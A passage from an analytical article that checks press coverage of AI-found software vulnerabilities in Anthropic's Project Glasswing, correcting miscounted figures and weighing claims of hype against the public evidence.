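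OpenAI's list of examples included no CVEs for OpenSSH or Chromium, but a reader of the Thai notice could easily have concluded that the two contained thousands of serious flaws between them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* avoided this mistake by quoting OpenAI's sentence in full.

The May count of ten thousand flaws changed more in press coverage. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* called the findings CVEs, although most of the flaws were secret and had no public identifier. According to Help Net Security, only 27 of the 88 published advisories from Anthropic's open-source scan had CVEs at that point. Partners such as Palo Alto Networks had published some more, but the total was far below ten thousand.

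Daily Security Review also wrote that all ten thousand flaws were in about 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic had said that its partners found them in their own software, and that its scan of open-source projects was separate. The article merged the two and presented the scan's 6,202 high and critical findings as a subset of the ten thousand. It compared 97 patches with the 1,094 confirmed serious flaws and concluded that maintainers had fixed less than 9% of them. But the 97 included patches for minor flaws. Anthropic's figure for serious flaws was 75 patched out of an estimated 530 reported, or 14%.

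Help Net Security made a different mistake when it wrote that Anthropic had "pointed" Mythos Preview at 281 projects and collected 23,019 candidates. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, of which 281 had received reports. The error makes the model look far more productive, with about 82 candidates per project instead of 23 or fewer. The article, which used figures compiled by the software security company Echo, was otherwise careful.

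Some people who repeated the counts reworded them in ways that suited their own interests. Cameron Coles, who runs marketing at the security company Cogent, wrote in the body of *Glasswing's First Month* that partners had found more than 10,000 "high- or critical-severity" flaws. In the headline, these became "10,000 critical vulnerabilities", and the summary warned that the coming surge would overwhelm any team that still fixed flaws manually.

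Sceptical coverage contained errors too. Besides describing 5,276 of Anthropic's findings as validated, Poireault wrote that 4,866 of them were "almost 13%". They are 92% of the 5,276 and about 13% of all 37,966 candidates. He also wrote that the 217 fixes were less than 0.5% of the candidates, but they are nearly 0.6%. These errors are small, but they show that sceptical articles need checking against the original as much as enthusiastic ones do.

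### Were the claims hype?

Critics questioned Anthropic's motives as soon as it announced Glasswing. The research firm Gartner wrote the next day, in *With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic Shows That Creating Exploits Is Easier* (2026), that the project showed a tension between trying to do right and "asserting dominance as an application security provider". In VulnCheck's November analysis, Garrity recalled that the lack of evidence at the launch had made him wonder whether it was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign", but he added that AI was an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities.

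Garrity's suspicion was reasonable in April, when readers could look up fewer than ten of the thousands of flaws. Since then, Mozilla, OpenSSL and many other projects have fixed flaws that AI systems found, so the idea that the companies made up their results no longer fits the evidence. The criticism that Anthropic exaggerated has held up better. Reviewers and maintainers lowered many of the model's severity ratings, and the count of reported flaws included many duplicates.

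Other critics claimed more than their evidence supported. In June, Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader correctly replied that Schneier couldn't know this while Anthropic was withholding the data. Anthropic's later test on OSS-Fuzz projects suggests that the model had a modest advantage.

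In July, a security expert told the Washington Examiner (*Security expert*, 2026) that Anthropic's warnings were hype intended to help it corner the market. Similarly, flyingpenguin called the security story "ALL marketing". Anthropic could have given software makers access without a polished public launch, but a private programme would not have warned the thousands of organisations outside it. Both a sincere company and a cynical one would therefore probably have sought publicity.

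Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, had defended the laboratories in February, after the claim of 500 flaws. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that language models are unusually well suited to finding vulnerabilities because they have many public examples to learn from and can test whether an idea works. He added that the laboratories have enormous amounts of money, which buys results in this field, and asked why anyone would think they were faking those results.

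This is a strong argument against outright fraud, and the public record supports it. It is a much weaker argument against exaggeration, because a company can publish a misleading total without inventing any flaws. It also undermines the counts as evidence of ability, since a larger total may show only that a rich company spent more. Even with its money, Anthropic said in October that it still didn't have enough people to validate what its models found.

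People also disagree about whether withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic anything. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that it was a serious sacrifice, because selling the model widely would probably have raised the company's revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, replies that he gave no source for that estimate and suggests that Anthropic may have been building excitement about an unfinished model before selling shares to the public.

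The model was finished enough for about 50 organisations to use, and Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws with its help. But Wiblin's estimate also looks doubtful as a measure of Anthropic's sacrifice, because the company planned from the start to charge participants and eventually to release models of this class more widely. The leaked draft shows that Anthropic wrote the warning before the launch, but it wrote the draft for publication, so the draft isn't evidence of what people there believed in private.

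Supporters of the restriction included people outside Anthropic, such as Willison (2026), who wrote *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* acknowledged that AI companies' warnings can seem like "a strange new form of marketing hype" and disclosed that its author's fiancé worked at Anthropic. It quoted Alex Stamos, a well-known security expert, who called Glasswing "really necessary".

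Stamos is chief product officer at Corridor, a cybersecurity company, and many people on the other side of the dispute also have something to sell. VulnCheck and AISLE, for example, sell security products. These commercial interests are a reason to check all the companies' figures, including Anthropic's, but some claims have held up well when outsiders checked them, such as AISLE's claim to have found 12 flaws in OpenSSL.
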